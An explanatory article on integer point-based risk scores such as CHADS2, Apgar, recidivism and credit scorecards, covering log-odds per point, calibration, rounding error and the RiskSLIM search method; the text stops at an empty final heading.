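# Risk scores with integer points: a shared scale for weighing evidence

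## What a point-based risk score is

A point-based risk score is a short formula that a person can calculate by hand. The user adds up a few whole numbers, one for each fact that applies to the case, and looks up the total in a table of probabilities. Doctors use these scores to estimate the risk of a stroke or of death in intensive care, parole boards use them to estimate the risk of a new arrest, and lenders use them to estimate the risk of default.

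CHADS2 is a good example because it has only five items. It estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Gage and colleagues introduced it in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001). The letters stand for congestive heart failure, hypertension (high blood pressure), age of 75 or more, diabetes, and an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode). Each of the first four is worth 1 point, and an earlier stroke or attack is worth 2, hence the 2 in the name.

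| Total | Patients | Strokes per 100 patient-years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1.9 | 1.2–3.0 |
| 1 | 463 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.8 |
| 2 | 523 | 4.0 | 3.1–5.1 |
| 3 | 337 | 5.9 | 4.6–7.3 |
| 4 | 220 | 8.5 | 6.3–11.1 |
| 5 | 65 | 12.5 | 8.2–17.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 18.2 | 10.5–27.4 |

A hypothetical 79-year-old man has high blood pressure and had a transient ischaemic attack two years ago, but he doesn't have heart failure or diabetes. He gets 1 point for his age, 1 for his blood pressure and 2 for the attack. His total is 4, which corresponds to a risk of about 8.5% a year. Without the attack, he would have 2 points and a risk of 4.0%.

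The rates describe people who take no drugs against clotting. They come from 1,733 American Medicare patients aged 65 to 95 who left hospital without a prescription for warfarin and had 94 strokes in 2,121 patient-years. Most users read the rates as yearly percentages, which makes little difference at low scores, but at 6 points a steady rate of 18.2 means a 16.6% chance of stroke within one year. The small number of patients at 6 points is a reason for more caution. There were only five, according to the American Heart Association's pocket guide *Prevention of Stroke in Nonvalvular Atrial Fibrillation*. Each rate is roughly 1.5 times the one above it, so the last rate probably depends more on an assumption that risk rises by a constant factor than on the data from those five patients.

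### Thresholds and risks

CHADS2 is what *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls a scoring system, a linear model whose users need only add, subtract and multiply a few small numbers. In a linear model, each input contributes a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other inputs are. The points are the model's whole-number weights, and some may be negative.

Some scoring systems give a yes-or-no answer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a condition in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if it is at least 40. Being female subtracts 6 points. Anyone with a total above 1 should go to a clinic for a test. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension has 2 points and a 65-year-old man with hypertension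 and a body mass index of 41 has 12, so both should go.

A risk score, such as CHADS2, is a scoring system with a table that turns each total into a probability. In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun used the same records of released prisoners to build a yes-or-no model and a risk score, both predicting arrest within three years. A man of 30 with six earlier arrests, none of them for a misdemeanour or under a local ordinance, gets 2 points from the yes-or-no model. This is over its threshold of 1, so it predicts an arrest. The risk score also gives him 2 points, and its table puts his risk at 73.1%. A man of 22 with the same record gets the same yes-or-no prediction, but the risk score puts his risk at 88.1%.

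A threshold rule fixes in advance how many false alarms to accept for each correct warning. Ustun and Rudin (2019) point out in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that users of a risk score can choose the cut-off after the model is in service, and change it when the stakes change. However, designers can tune a threshold rule for accuracy at the one cut-off people will use.

### Trees, decimals and black boxes

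A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the last answer gives a prediction. Trees handle interactions well, which are cases where one fact matters only when another is present. A scoring system can do this only if its designer adds an item for the combination. For example, diabetes adds 1 point to a CHADS2 score whether the patient is 60 or 90, while a tree could include the question about diabetes only for patients under 75.

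An ordinary regression has the same additive form as a scoring system, but its weights can be any decimals. Rudin and colleagues compare the sleep apnea points (4, 4, 2, 2 and −6) with weights such as 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8, and ask what could keep a person's score low after he develops hypertension. With whole numbers, it is quick to see that hypertension adds 4 points and that he could lose 4 by bringing a body mass index of over 40 below 30. Most people would want a calculator to work this out with the decimals.

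Rudin and colleagues define a black box as a formula that is too complicated for any human to understand, or one that its owner keeps secret. Even a five-line points table is a black box to everyone outside the company if the company refuses to publish it. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and parole boards use to predict reoffending, which could require more than 130 variables. Rudin and Ustun describe Glen Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who lost his chance of parole because of a wrongly calculated COMPAS score. He had little means of finding out how it had been calculated, whereas anyone can recheck a CHADS2 total in seconds.

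That ease depends on sparsity, the use of only a few inputs. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, and add that a short list makes it easier to spot typing errors and work out what would change a prediction. They do not treat shorter as always better, and they cite earlier authors who thought people resist very simple descriptions of complicated matters.

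### Odds, log-odds and two kinds of accuracy

If 20 out of 100 released prisoners are arrested again, the probability of arrest is 0.2. The odds are the 20 who are arrested divided by the 80 who are not, which is 0.25, or 1 to 4. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1−p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 and log-odds of +1.39.

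Log-odds are useful because probabilities make a poor scale for adding. Nobody at 90% can take on another 20 percentage points. Log-odds have no floor and no ceiling, so a model can add as many contributions as it likes, and the logistic function turns the sum s back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where e is about 2.718.

In Rudin and Ustun's recidivism score the printed risks fit this formula if s is the total minus 1. The man of 30 has a total of 2, so s is 1 and p is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73.1%. Each extra point adds the same amount to the log-odds but a varying amount to the probability:

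| Total | Log-odds | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0.14 | 11.9% |
| 0 | −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

Raising the score from 0 to 1 increases the risk by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases the risk by only 7. In other scores, a point may add more or less than one unit of log-odds.

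A user can judge how far to trust such a table by its calibration and its AUC. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the frequencies later observed. For example, if the table is well calibrated, about 73 in 100 men with a total of 2 should be arrested. The AUC (short for the area under a curve comparing true and false alarms) measures only ranking, as the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher total than a random case without it. Suppose two men who were arrested had totals of 4 and 1, and three who were not had totals of 0, 0 and 2. The arrested man has the higher total in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for coin-tossing.

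A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a score that gave every prisoner the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank them. The recidivism score is a milder case. In tests on records not used to build it, its predicted risks were close to the observed ones, differing by 1.7 percentage points on average, but its AUC was a moderate 0.697.

CHADS2 shows the opposite danger. In the ATRIA cohort, a different group of patients from the one it was first tested on, the score ranked patients tolerably well, but its original table greatly overstated the risk to patients with 0 points. Gage and colleagues had found an AUC (medical papers usually call it the c statistic) of 0.82, against 0.68 and 0.74 for the two older schemes they combined to make the score. *A New Risk Scheme to Predict Ischemic Stroke and Other Thromboembolism* reports an AUC of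 0.69 for CHADS2 in the ATRIA cohort. Higher totals still went with more strokes and clots, apart from a dip at 5 points, where the patients had only 19 events. But at 0 points the rate was 0.36 per 100 person-years, about a fifth of the 1.9 in the original table.

### From parole boards to intensive care

Hornell Hart proposed in 1923 that parole boards score candidates and work out the rate of violation at each score, and the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess put this into practice in 1928. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, reports that Illinois held more than seven thousand prisoners, its parole board was badly short of staff, and members might give an inmate two or three minutes. The board's chairman asked Burgess and two law professors to study the system.

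Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and sorted them by 21 items such as type of offence, nationality and number of associates. A man got one point for each category he belonged to that had a violation rate below the overall rate. A higher total therefore meant a lower risk, the reverse of CHADS2. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the resulting table, in which 1.5% of the 68 men with 16 to 21 points violated parole, as did 76% of the 25 men with 2 to 4 points.

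Few men were at those extremes. Schuessler reports that Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Duncan examined 22 published parole tables and found that the tables reduced prediction errors by only 16% on average, compared with making the same prediction for everyone. Ohlin also found that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21, an early argument for sparsity. Calibration was a bigger problem. Michael Hakeem checked a 1938 Illinois table against men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that violation rates were consistently lower than predicted, by about 13% on average, so the table was out of date almost immediately.

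Apgar (1953), in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, applied the same method to newborns. One minute after birth, each baby got 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and the points were added up. Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist, cited an earlier summed score from the treatment of drug addiction. Nine of 65 babies with totals of 0 to 2 died, compared with one of 772 with totals of 8 to 10. Hospitals worldwide now use the score routinely, according to the US National Library of Medicine.

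Intensive care scores such as APACHE and SAPS, which estimate a patient's risk of dying, followed from the 1980s. Rudin and Ustun list many others now in use, including scores for heart attacks, post-traumatic stress and inflammation, and, in criminal justice, the Ohio Risk Assessment System and the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. They say the vast majority of predictive models in American healthcare and justice are scoring systems. Ustun and Rudin list credit scoring as another use. Some older scores also remain in use, such as CHADS2, which Ono, Iwasaki and colleagues (2022), in *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, kept for Japan after American and European guidelines had moved to a longer successor.

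### Three claims for the points

Visible points are appealing partly because they make a score quick to use. The broader case for them rests on three claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

Points put all inputs on a single scale. Age, diabetes and a previous stroke have no natural common unit, but in CHADS2 a previous stroke counts as much as diabetes and high blood pressure combined. Whether that comparison is meaningful depends on what a point represents and whether it represents the same thing for every input.

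The points also don't necessarily show how much each input matters. A baby can get up to 2 points for heart rate and up to 2 for colour, but Apgar found in her paper that heart rate was the most important of her five signs and concluded that colour at one minute was relatively unimportant.

The remaining claim concerns facts missing from the database. Suppose the doctor of the 79-year-old knows that he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets. CHADS2 has no row for that. Ustun and Rudin hold that users of a risk score can override its predictions "in an informed manner", and the natural way to do so would be to decide how many points the extra fact is worth and add them. A similar idea dates from the 1930s, when Ferris Laune argued that intimate knowledge of a prisoner should at least supplement his file, and collected inmates' hunches about 150 fellow prisoners. According to Schuessler,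 when Ohlin and Richard Lawrence compared the hunches with what 110 of those men went on to do, the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's points, and neither had done much better than the overall rate. That comparison doesn't show whether adding the hunches to the points would have improved the predictions.

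## What one point stands for

In a risk score, a point is a fixed step in log-odds, so it multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed number. To see why, let T be a case's total, including any starting value that every case gets, and let m be the multiplier, the number of points that make up one unit of log-odds. Then:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−T/m))

odds = risk / (1 − risk) = e^(T/m)

odds with one more point = e^((T + 1)/m) = e^(T/m) × e^(1/m)

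Each extra point multiplies the odds by e^(1/m), whatever T was and whichever input the point came from. A negative point divides the odds by the same number.

### The recidivism score

Rudin and Ustun built their recidivism score with RiskSLIM, a program that searches for the best whole-number points. The score has five items, and m is 1.

| Item | Points | Effect on the odds of arrest |
|---|---|---|
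| Two or more earlier arrests | 1 | × 2.72 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 1 more | × 2.72 again |
| An earlier arrest under a local ordinance | 1 | × 2.72 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 | × 2.72 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | ÷ 2.72 |

The starting value is −1. Users never see it, because the printed table of risks already includes it. If none of the five items applies to a man, his printed total is 0 and his risk is 26.9%.

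Suppose three prisoners have no arrests under a local ordinance. One is 22 with one earlier arrest, one is 30 with three, and one is 45 with six. All three have a printed total of 1 and a risk of 50.0%. On this scale, being 40 or over cancels the extra point for a fifth arrest.

Points can also put a medical reading and a past event on the same scale. 2HELPS2B, a RiskSLIM score for patients in intensive care, estimates the chance of a seizure within 24 hours. It adds 2 points for brief rhythmic discharges on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and 1 point for an earlier seizure. The discharges therefore multiply the odds of a seizure by 7.4, and the earlier seizure multiplies them by 2.7.

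The 2HELPS2B table and Ustun and Rudin's table for predicting a high income contain the same percentages as the recidivism table, from 11.9% to 95.3%. Their table for predicting whether a customer will open a bank account has the same steps but runs from 4.7% to 88.1%. The tables share these steps because m is 1 and the starting value is a whole number in all of them, so the log-odds are always whole numbers too.

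### Smaller steps

Other scores divide the scale more finely. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives a score for the chance that a breast lesion is malignant, based on patients who had a biopsy. An irregular shape adds 4 points, being 60 or older adds 3 and a spiky margin adds 2. An oval shape subtracts 2 and a sharply defined margin subtracts 5. The risk is 50.0% at 2 points, 57.6% at 3 and 64.8% at 4, so m is about 3.3.

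Each point in this score multiplies the odds by only 1.36. The 4 points for an irregular shape multiply them by 3.4, not much more than a single point does in the recidivism score. So you can't meaningfully compare points from different scores without knowing m for each.

Designers often set m by multiplying their regression weights by a convenient number before rounding. Ustun and Rudin report that the designers of SAPS II multiplied by 10, and that those of EDACS, a score for patients with chest pain, multiplied by 8 to get sensible whole numbers.

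### Weight of evidence

The idea of adding up evidence in logarithms is older than most of these scores. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, has a simple form in odds:

odds after learning a fact = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the fact is among cases with the outcome as among cases without it. If a symptom is three times as common among people with a disease, finding it multiplies the odds of disease by 3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the symptom adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds.

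Alan Turing used this method at Bletchley Park during the Second World War to judge guesses about the settings of German naval Enigma machines. His colleague I. J. Good later wrote about it at length under the name "weight of evidence". Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* quotes his definition, the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds, and notes that other statisticians had published on such factors before Turing used them. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good called the topic almost as important as probability.

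Turing's unit was the ban, which multiplies the odds by 10. A deciban, or a tenth of a ban, multiplies them by 1.26. I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that a person could perceive directly. Some computer scientists prefer bits. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* counts each likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 as one bit.

In 1984, David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones applied these weights to patients with dyspepsia (indigestion). They based each symptom's weight on its likelihood ratio, then used logistic regression to correct for symptoms that overlap. A doctor could add up the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

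### Points to double the odds

Lenders use the same arithmetic. They sort each fact about an applicant into bins, such as ranges of income, and calculate a weight of evidence for each bin. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) defines this weight as the logarithm of the share of good borrowers in the bin divided by the share of bad borrowers in it. For example, if 10% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones have nearly used up their credit limits, the weight for that bin is ln(0.10/0.20), or −0.69. A weight of 0 means the bin has the same risk as the whole population.

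A logistic regression then combines the bins, and the lender converts the result into points. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), lenders still use such scorecards widely, and regulators accept them. The usual conversion requires three choices. In an example from DZone's *credit scoring analytics and scorecard development*, a score of 600 stands for odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds. These are the odds that a borrower will repay, so more points mean less risk:

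score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds / 50)

A score of 620 therefore means odds of 100 to 1 and a default risk of 1.0%, while 580 means 25 to 1 and a risk of 3.8%. The multiplier is 20/ln 2, or 28.9. In a scorecard from *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014), each point is worth 0.0322 units of log-odds, so doubling the odds takes about 21.5 points.

The table below puts several scores on Turing's scale. The CHADS2 figure comes from treating its yearly stroke rates as probabilities, and the EDACS and SAPS II figures come from the regressions used to set their points.

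| Score | Multiplier m | One point multiplies the odds by | Decibans per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism score | 1 | 2.72 | 4.3 |
| CHADS2 | about 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.8 |
| Breast lesion score | about 3.3 | 1.36 | 1.3 |
| EDACS | 8 | 1.13 | 0.5 |
| SAPS II | 10 | 1.11 | 0.4 |
| DZone's credit example | 28.9 | 1.04 | 0.15 |

If Good was right about perception, a SAPS II point is about as small as a person could notice, and a credit point is far too small to notice. But his limit was a personal impression, apparently not based on an experiment. The finer scales are useful in practice because rounding to whole points changes the prediction very little. They make the sums longer, but this doesn't matter when a computer does them, as at a bank.

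### Points as years of age

In the method that Lisa Sullivan and other Framingham Heart Study researchers set out in 2004, one point usually stands for the increase in risk that goes with being five years older. The study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948.

Suppose that in a regression, each year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds of heart disease and smoking adds 0.70. If one point stands for five years of age, it equals 0.25 in log-odds, and m is 4. Smoking then gets 0.70/0.25, or 2.8, which rounds to 3 points. A doctor can tell a patient, without mentioning odds, that a smoker has about the same risk as a non-smoker who is 15 years older and otherwise alike.

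A point corresponds to a fixed number of years only if risk rises steadily with age. If risk rises faster after 70 than before, five years adds more risk for an older patient than for a younger one.

### What points don't measure

One point in the recidivism score can add anywhere from 7 to 23 percentage points of risk, depending on the starting risk, so a point is not the same as a percentage point. For small steps, the increase per point is roughly risk × (1 − risk) / m, which is largest at a risk of 50%, where it equals 25/m percentage points. One point from any item can therefore add at most 25 percentage points in the recidivism score and about 7.6 in the breast lesion score.

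At low risks, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so a point multiplies the risk itself by nearly e^(1/m). When m is 1, a point raises a risk of 1% to 2.7%. At the top of the recidivism table, a point raises the risk from 88.1% to 95.3%, which is an increase of less than a tenth. The rule that "an extra arrest nearly triples the risk" is therefore badly wrong for high-risk prisoners.

Points also contain more information than ranks, which can show that one applicant is a worse risk than another but not by how much. If a designer squared every total in a score with no negative totals, the cases would stay in the same order and the AUC would stay the same, but the gaps between cases would change.

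Standardised regression coefficients are another related measure. Each is a weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its input, which measures how much the input varies in the population. Suppose two items are each worth 1 point, with m = 1, and that half of all prisoners have the first while only 2% have the second. The standardised coefficients are 0.50 and 0.14, because they partly reflect how common the items are. For a prisoner who has both, each item multiplies the odds by 2.72.

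A point also doesn't measure the effect of changing something. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose risk of default looks like 10% until the lender learns about his credit card balances, and 20% afterwards. That information multiplies the odds by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. But paying off the cards might not bring his risk back to 10%, because the balances may be a sign of some other problem, such as an unsteady income, that would remain.

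Finally, the points in a risk score reflect only how likely an outcome is, not how much it matters. The recidivism score predicts an arrest for any offence, so two men with 3 points each have the same predicted risk even if one is likely to steal a bicycle and the other to kill someone. Other weights do express importance, such as those of a committee choosing between treatments, which might give survival a weight of 5 and comfort a weight of 2.

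Points don't measure what anyone deserves, either. Being under 25 adds a point to the recidivism score, yet courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is, that judges have to combine its score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and that many judges may not know this. If the seriousness of a crime helps to predict a new arrest, a designer could give it points. Seriousness also affects what sentence is fair, but evidence about the likelihood of a new arrest can't settle that.

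### Overlapping and interacting facts

Adding points only works if each fact is worth the same amount whatever else is true of the case. This fails most simply when facts overlap. Sudjianto and Burakov consider two records of the same missed payment. If each record has a likelihood ratio of 3, a lender who counts both multiplies the odds by 9, although the second record contains nothing new.

Logistic regression deals with overlap by fitting all the weights together. The duplicates would share a weight of ln 3, and the total would be right. But the points for an item then depend on which other items are in the score. They measure what the item adds once the others are known, which may be quite different from its weight of evidence when taken alone.

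Sometimes a weight has the wrong sign. McDonald, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Linearity of Scorecard Log-Odds*, found that this can happen when bins are strongly correlated, because one weight may offset another that is too large. Missing data are a common cause of such correlation. If a credit bureau can't match an applicant's address, for example, several items are blank at once. The total of such a score may still be useful, but reading a single row as evidence would be a mistake.

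Refitting the weights doesn't help when facts interact. Sudjianto and Burakov describe an extreme case with two independent facts, each true half the time, in which the risk depends only on whether the two match. Suppose the risk is 10% if they match and 30% if they don't. Knowing just one fact still leaves the risk at 20%, so a points score would give both facts 0 points and predict 20% for everybody. The score would need an extra item for "the two facts differ".

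They also simulated a milder case, in which the age of an applicant's credit file was a good or bad sign depending on how much of their available credit they were using. An ordinary weight of evidence often missed this effect because it averages over all applicants. Since they built the effect into the simulation, the result shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is in real lending.

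The recidivism score assumes that an arrest under a local ordinance multiplies the odds by 2.72 whether a man is 20 or 50. Its good calibration only weakly supports this assumption. The usual calibration measure groups people by their totals, so if the score overestimated the risk of young men and underestimated that of older men with the same total, the errors could cancel out. A better test would compare predicted and observed risks within each age group.

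### Cut-offs

Most points scores turn measurements into yes-or-no items, which makes the estimated risk jump at the cutoffs. In the breast lesion score, a woman of 59 with 0 points has an estimated risk of 35.2%. On her sixtieth birthday she gets 3 points and the estimate rises to 57.6%, although the lesion has not changed.

The 3 points describe an average difference between patients on either side of 60. They probably exaggerate the difference between women of 59 and 61, and understate the difference between women of 35 and 85. The choice of cut-off is also partly arbitrary. Liu and colleagues print a second score, built from the same data, that adds 1 point at 45 and another 3 at 60. Only the second score gives a woman of 50 a point for her age. Yet the two scores had almost the same AUC on cases held back for testing, at 0.853 and 0.859.

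More cut-offs make the jumps smaller. EDACS puts patients into five-year age bands and adds 2 points for each band. With an m of 8, moving up one band multiplies the odds by 1.28. Another solution is to multiply the points by the measurement itself. Ustun and Rudin's spam filter does this with the frequencies of words and symbols, for example by multiplying the frequency of dollar signs by 5. But its totals are decimals, which few people would want to work out by hand.

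### When the table and the points come apart

Every point has the same effect on the odds only if the table of risks follows the logistic formula. Some designers choose the points first and then fill in the table with the rates they observed at each total. Ustun and Rudin describe one example, TIMI, a score for heart patients. Its designers gave 1 point for each risk factor, then set the risk at each total to the share of patients with that total in a test group who had an event.

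This makes the table accurate for the test group, but the steps in risk between totals can be any size. Suppose the observed risks at totals of 2, 3 and 4 are 10%, 20% and 22%. The third point multiplies the odds by 2.25 and the fourth by only 1.13. The same item could add the third point for one patient and the fourth for another, so its effect on the odds depends on the patient's other points.

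A higher total may not mean a higher observed risk. When Ustun and Rudin tried different ways of rounding the weights for a seizure score, one result suggested that patients with 3.5 points might have more seizures than patients with 4. The doctors they worked with said such reversals could affect whether physicians accepted a score. In small groups, a reversal may be due to chance, in which case a smooth formula is likely to be a better guide than the raw rates.

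The opposite mistake is to change the points and keep the old formula. Ustun and Rudin tested a common shortcut, which is to scale up the weights until the largest is 5 and round them. They then calculated the risks as if m were still 1. On the records of released prisoners, the shortcut ranked people almost as well as the RiskSLIM score (AUC 0.692 versus about 0.70). But its predicted risks, many of them close to 0% or 100%, were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for RiskSLIM. Fitting a new logistic curve to the totals, which in effect re-estimates m and the starting value, brought the risks closer to the observed ones but couldn't correct totals that were in the wrong order.

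Even a scorecard fitted by logistic regression can depart from the formula. McDonald and colleagues at Lloyds Banking Group compared predicted and actual log-odds for one of the bank's scorecards and found a pronounced curve where there should have been a straight line. Both methods they used to build the scorecard produced a curve, though it was milder with logistic regression. They say they have seen similar curves, to varying degrees, in many other scorecards.

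Their explanation starts from how scores are spread out in each group. If the scores of good and bad borrowers both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the log-odds at a score s include the term

s² × (1/(2σ₁²) − 1/(2σ₂²))

or the same term with its sign reversed, depending on which outcome the odds describe. It disappears only if the two spreads are equal. In the Lloyds data they weren't, partly because of correlated bins. Removing the most correlated bins straightened the line, but removing every correlation above 0.1 cost about half of the scorecard's ranking power as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus 1.

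The curve does no harm if a bank only accepts or rejects applicants in order of risk. It matters if the bank uses the implied probabilities to set aside money for losses, because 20 points may double the odds in one part of the range and not in another. One remedy, used in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025), is to fit a cubic curve that converts raw scores into ones with the desired odds and the desired number of points to double them. This can make the same number of points double the odds throughout the range. But if a lender did this to an ordinary scorecard, each item would no longer be worth a fixed number of points, because the same fact would move a low score and a high score by different amounts.

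## How the points are chosen and what small integers cost in accuracy

The three main ways to choose points are to ask a panel of experts, to fit a regression and round its weights, or to have a computer search for the whole numbers that best fit the data. The choice of method often affects accuracy more than using whole numbers does.

### Expert panels

Many widely used clinical scores come from expert consensus and guidelines rather than from calculations on large datasets, according to *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026). Ustun and Rudin say this of CHADS2 and the National Early Warning Score, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse.

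Experts can write a score before anyone has collected data, and doctors are likely to accept points that match what they already believe. But nobody knows how much better other points would have done. If the score predicts badly, its designers can't tell whether they chose the wrong points or no short score would have worked.

*Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) argues that many of these scores need updating for current practice and changing populations. It describes a program that refits the points of the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, which predicts falls in hospital. One difficulty is that hospital records also reflect what staff did to prevent falls. If nurses watch confused patients closely, those patients may fall no more often than others, and a program that didn't correct for this would give confusion too few points.

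### Rounding a regression

The usual way to use data is to fit a logistic regression and round each weight to the nearest whole number. Rudin and colleagues give an example in which this goes badly wrong:

| Weight in the regression | Points after rounding |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5 |
| 6.1 | 6 |
| 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 (two items) | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0 |
| smaller weights, down to 0.05 | 0 |

Small weights that are rounded to zero can add up to a large error. If the five items with weights from 0.31 to 0.24 all apply to someone, they add 1.35 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 3.9. This would raise a risk of 20% to 49%, but the rounded score leaves it at 20%.

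Multiplying the weights before rounding doesn't help here if the points have to stay small. If the limit is 5 points, the designer has to shrink the 6.1, and the small weights still round to 0. To give even the 0.31 a single point, the designer would have to multiply every weight by more than 1.6, which would turn the 6.1 into 10 points.

The regression may also be a poor starting point. To limit the number of inputs, designers often use the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' sizes. A heavy penalty reduces most weights to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a lasso model has weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which the penalty has already distorted. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Before rounding, the first item multiplied the odds by 4.3 and the third by 2.3. Afterwards, both multiply them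 by 2.7.

The largest error that rounding can cause in a single item's weight shrinks as m, the number of points per unit of log-odds, grows. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a point, which changes the odds by a factor of at most e^(0.5/m). When m is 1, this factor is 1.65, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 62%. When m is 3.3, as in the breast lesion score, the factor is 1.16, enough to turn 50% into 54%.

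### RiskSLIM

Ustun and Rudin's solution is to search for whole-number points directly. Their earlier program, SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), does this for yes-or-no scores, such as the sleep apnea screen, by minimising the number of wrong predictions. RiskSLIM does it for risk scores. It looks for the points that minimise

(1/n) × Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of inputs used)

Here n is the number of cases and sᵢ is the total for case i, including the starting value. The label yᵢ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The points must be whole numbers within a range that the user sets, such as −5 to 5.

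The first part of the formula is the logistic loss. For each case, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what happened. If a score gives a prisoner an 88.1% risk of arrest and police arrest him, his loss is 0.13. If they don't, it is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, which pushes the program towards well-calibrated scores.

C₀ is the penalty for each extra input. When C₀ is 0.01, the program adds an input only if doing so cuts the average loss by more than 0.01. Users can also set a firm limit on the number of inputs and make C₀ tiny, as Ustun and Rudin did in their tests.

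Testing every possible score would take far too long. The recidivism data have 48 possible inputs, and even before choosing a starting value, there are about 171 billion ways to pick five of them and give each a nonzero whole number of points from −5 to 5.

#### The search

RiskSLIM can skip most of these scores because the logistic loss, plotted against the points, is shaped like a bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one place lies on or below it everywhere else. Several of these planes, called cuts, together approximate the bowl from below. This approximation is quick to search because the program only needs the full records when it calculates a new cut.

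Older cutting-plane methods find the best whole-number solution on the copy, add a cut there and repeat. Each round requires an exact answer and takes longer than the last. When Ustun and Rudin tried this on artificial data with 20 inputs and 50,000 cases, it stalled in round 86 and still had a poor risk score after six hours.

Their lattice cutting-plane algorithm does a single search instead:

1. It finds the lowest point on the copy, temporarily allowing fractions.
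2. If the answer contains a fraction, such as 2.4 points for age, it splits the search in two. One branch allows at most 2 points for age and the other at least 3.
3. If the answer contains only whole numbers, it calculates the true loss and adds a cut there.
4. It drops any branch where even the copy, which never overestimates the loss, is no better than the best score so far.

On the same artificial data, this algorithm came within 10% of the best possible result in 9 minutes and found the best score in just under four hours. Ustun and Rudin then made it faster, partly by "polishing" each new score, which means changing the points for one item at a time as long as this reduces the loss.

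#### The certificate of optimality

The search also produces a lower bound on the loss of any score it hasn't yet ruled out. The optimality gap is the difference between this bound and the lowest loss found so far, as a percentage of that loss. When the gap reaches zero, the program has proved that no score within the user's limits fits the data better. Ustun and Rudin call this proof a certificate of optimality.

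The recidivism score had an average loss of 0.609 and a gap of 3.9%, so no other score with at most five inputs and points from −5 to 5 could have a loss below about 0.585. For comparison, predicting the average risk of 59% for every prisoner would give a loss of 0.677.

A large gap means that better points may exist. For the high-income score, RiskSLIM had a gap of 9.7% after 20 minutes and a loss of 0.385. A simpler method that rounded and polished many regressions had already found a score with a loss of 0.383.

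A gap of zero means only that the score is the best fit to the records supplied, given the inputs and limits the user chose. The score may still work poorly in another hospital. If a certified score fits its own data badly, more searching won't help, and the designers have to relax their limits or find better inputs.

#### Constraints

Users can add requirements to the search. Ustun and Rudin's examples include using 5 to 10 inputs, using no more than three age cut-offs, and including either "male" or "female" but not both. A user can require a predicted risk of at least 90% for men with hypertension, or limit how much the share of people flagged by the score differs between two groups. Users can also fix the direction of an item's effect, so that an earlier seizure, for example, never lowers the predicted risk of another.

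It is hard to meet such requirements by rounding, because a regression that satisfies them may no longer do so once its weights change.

### A seizure score in hospitals

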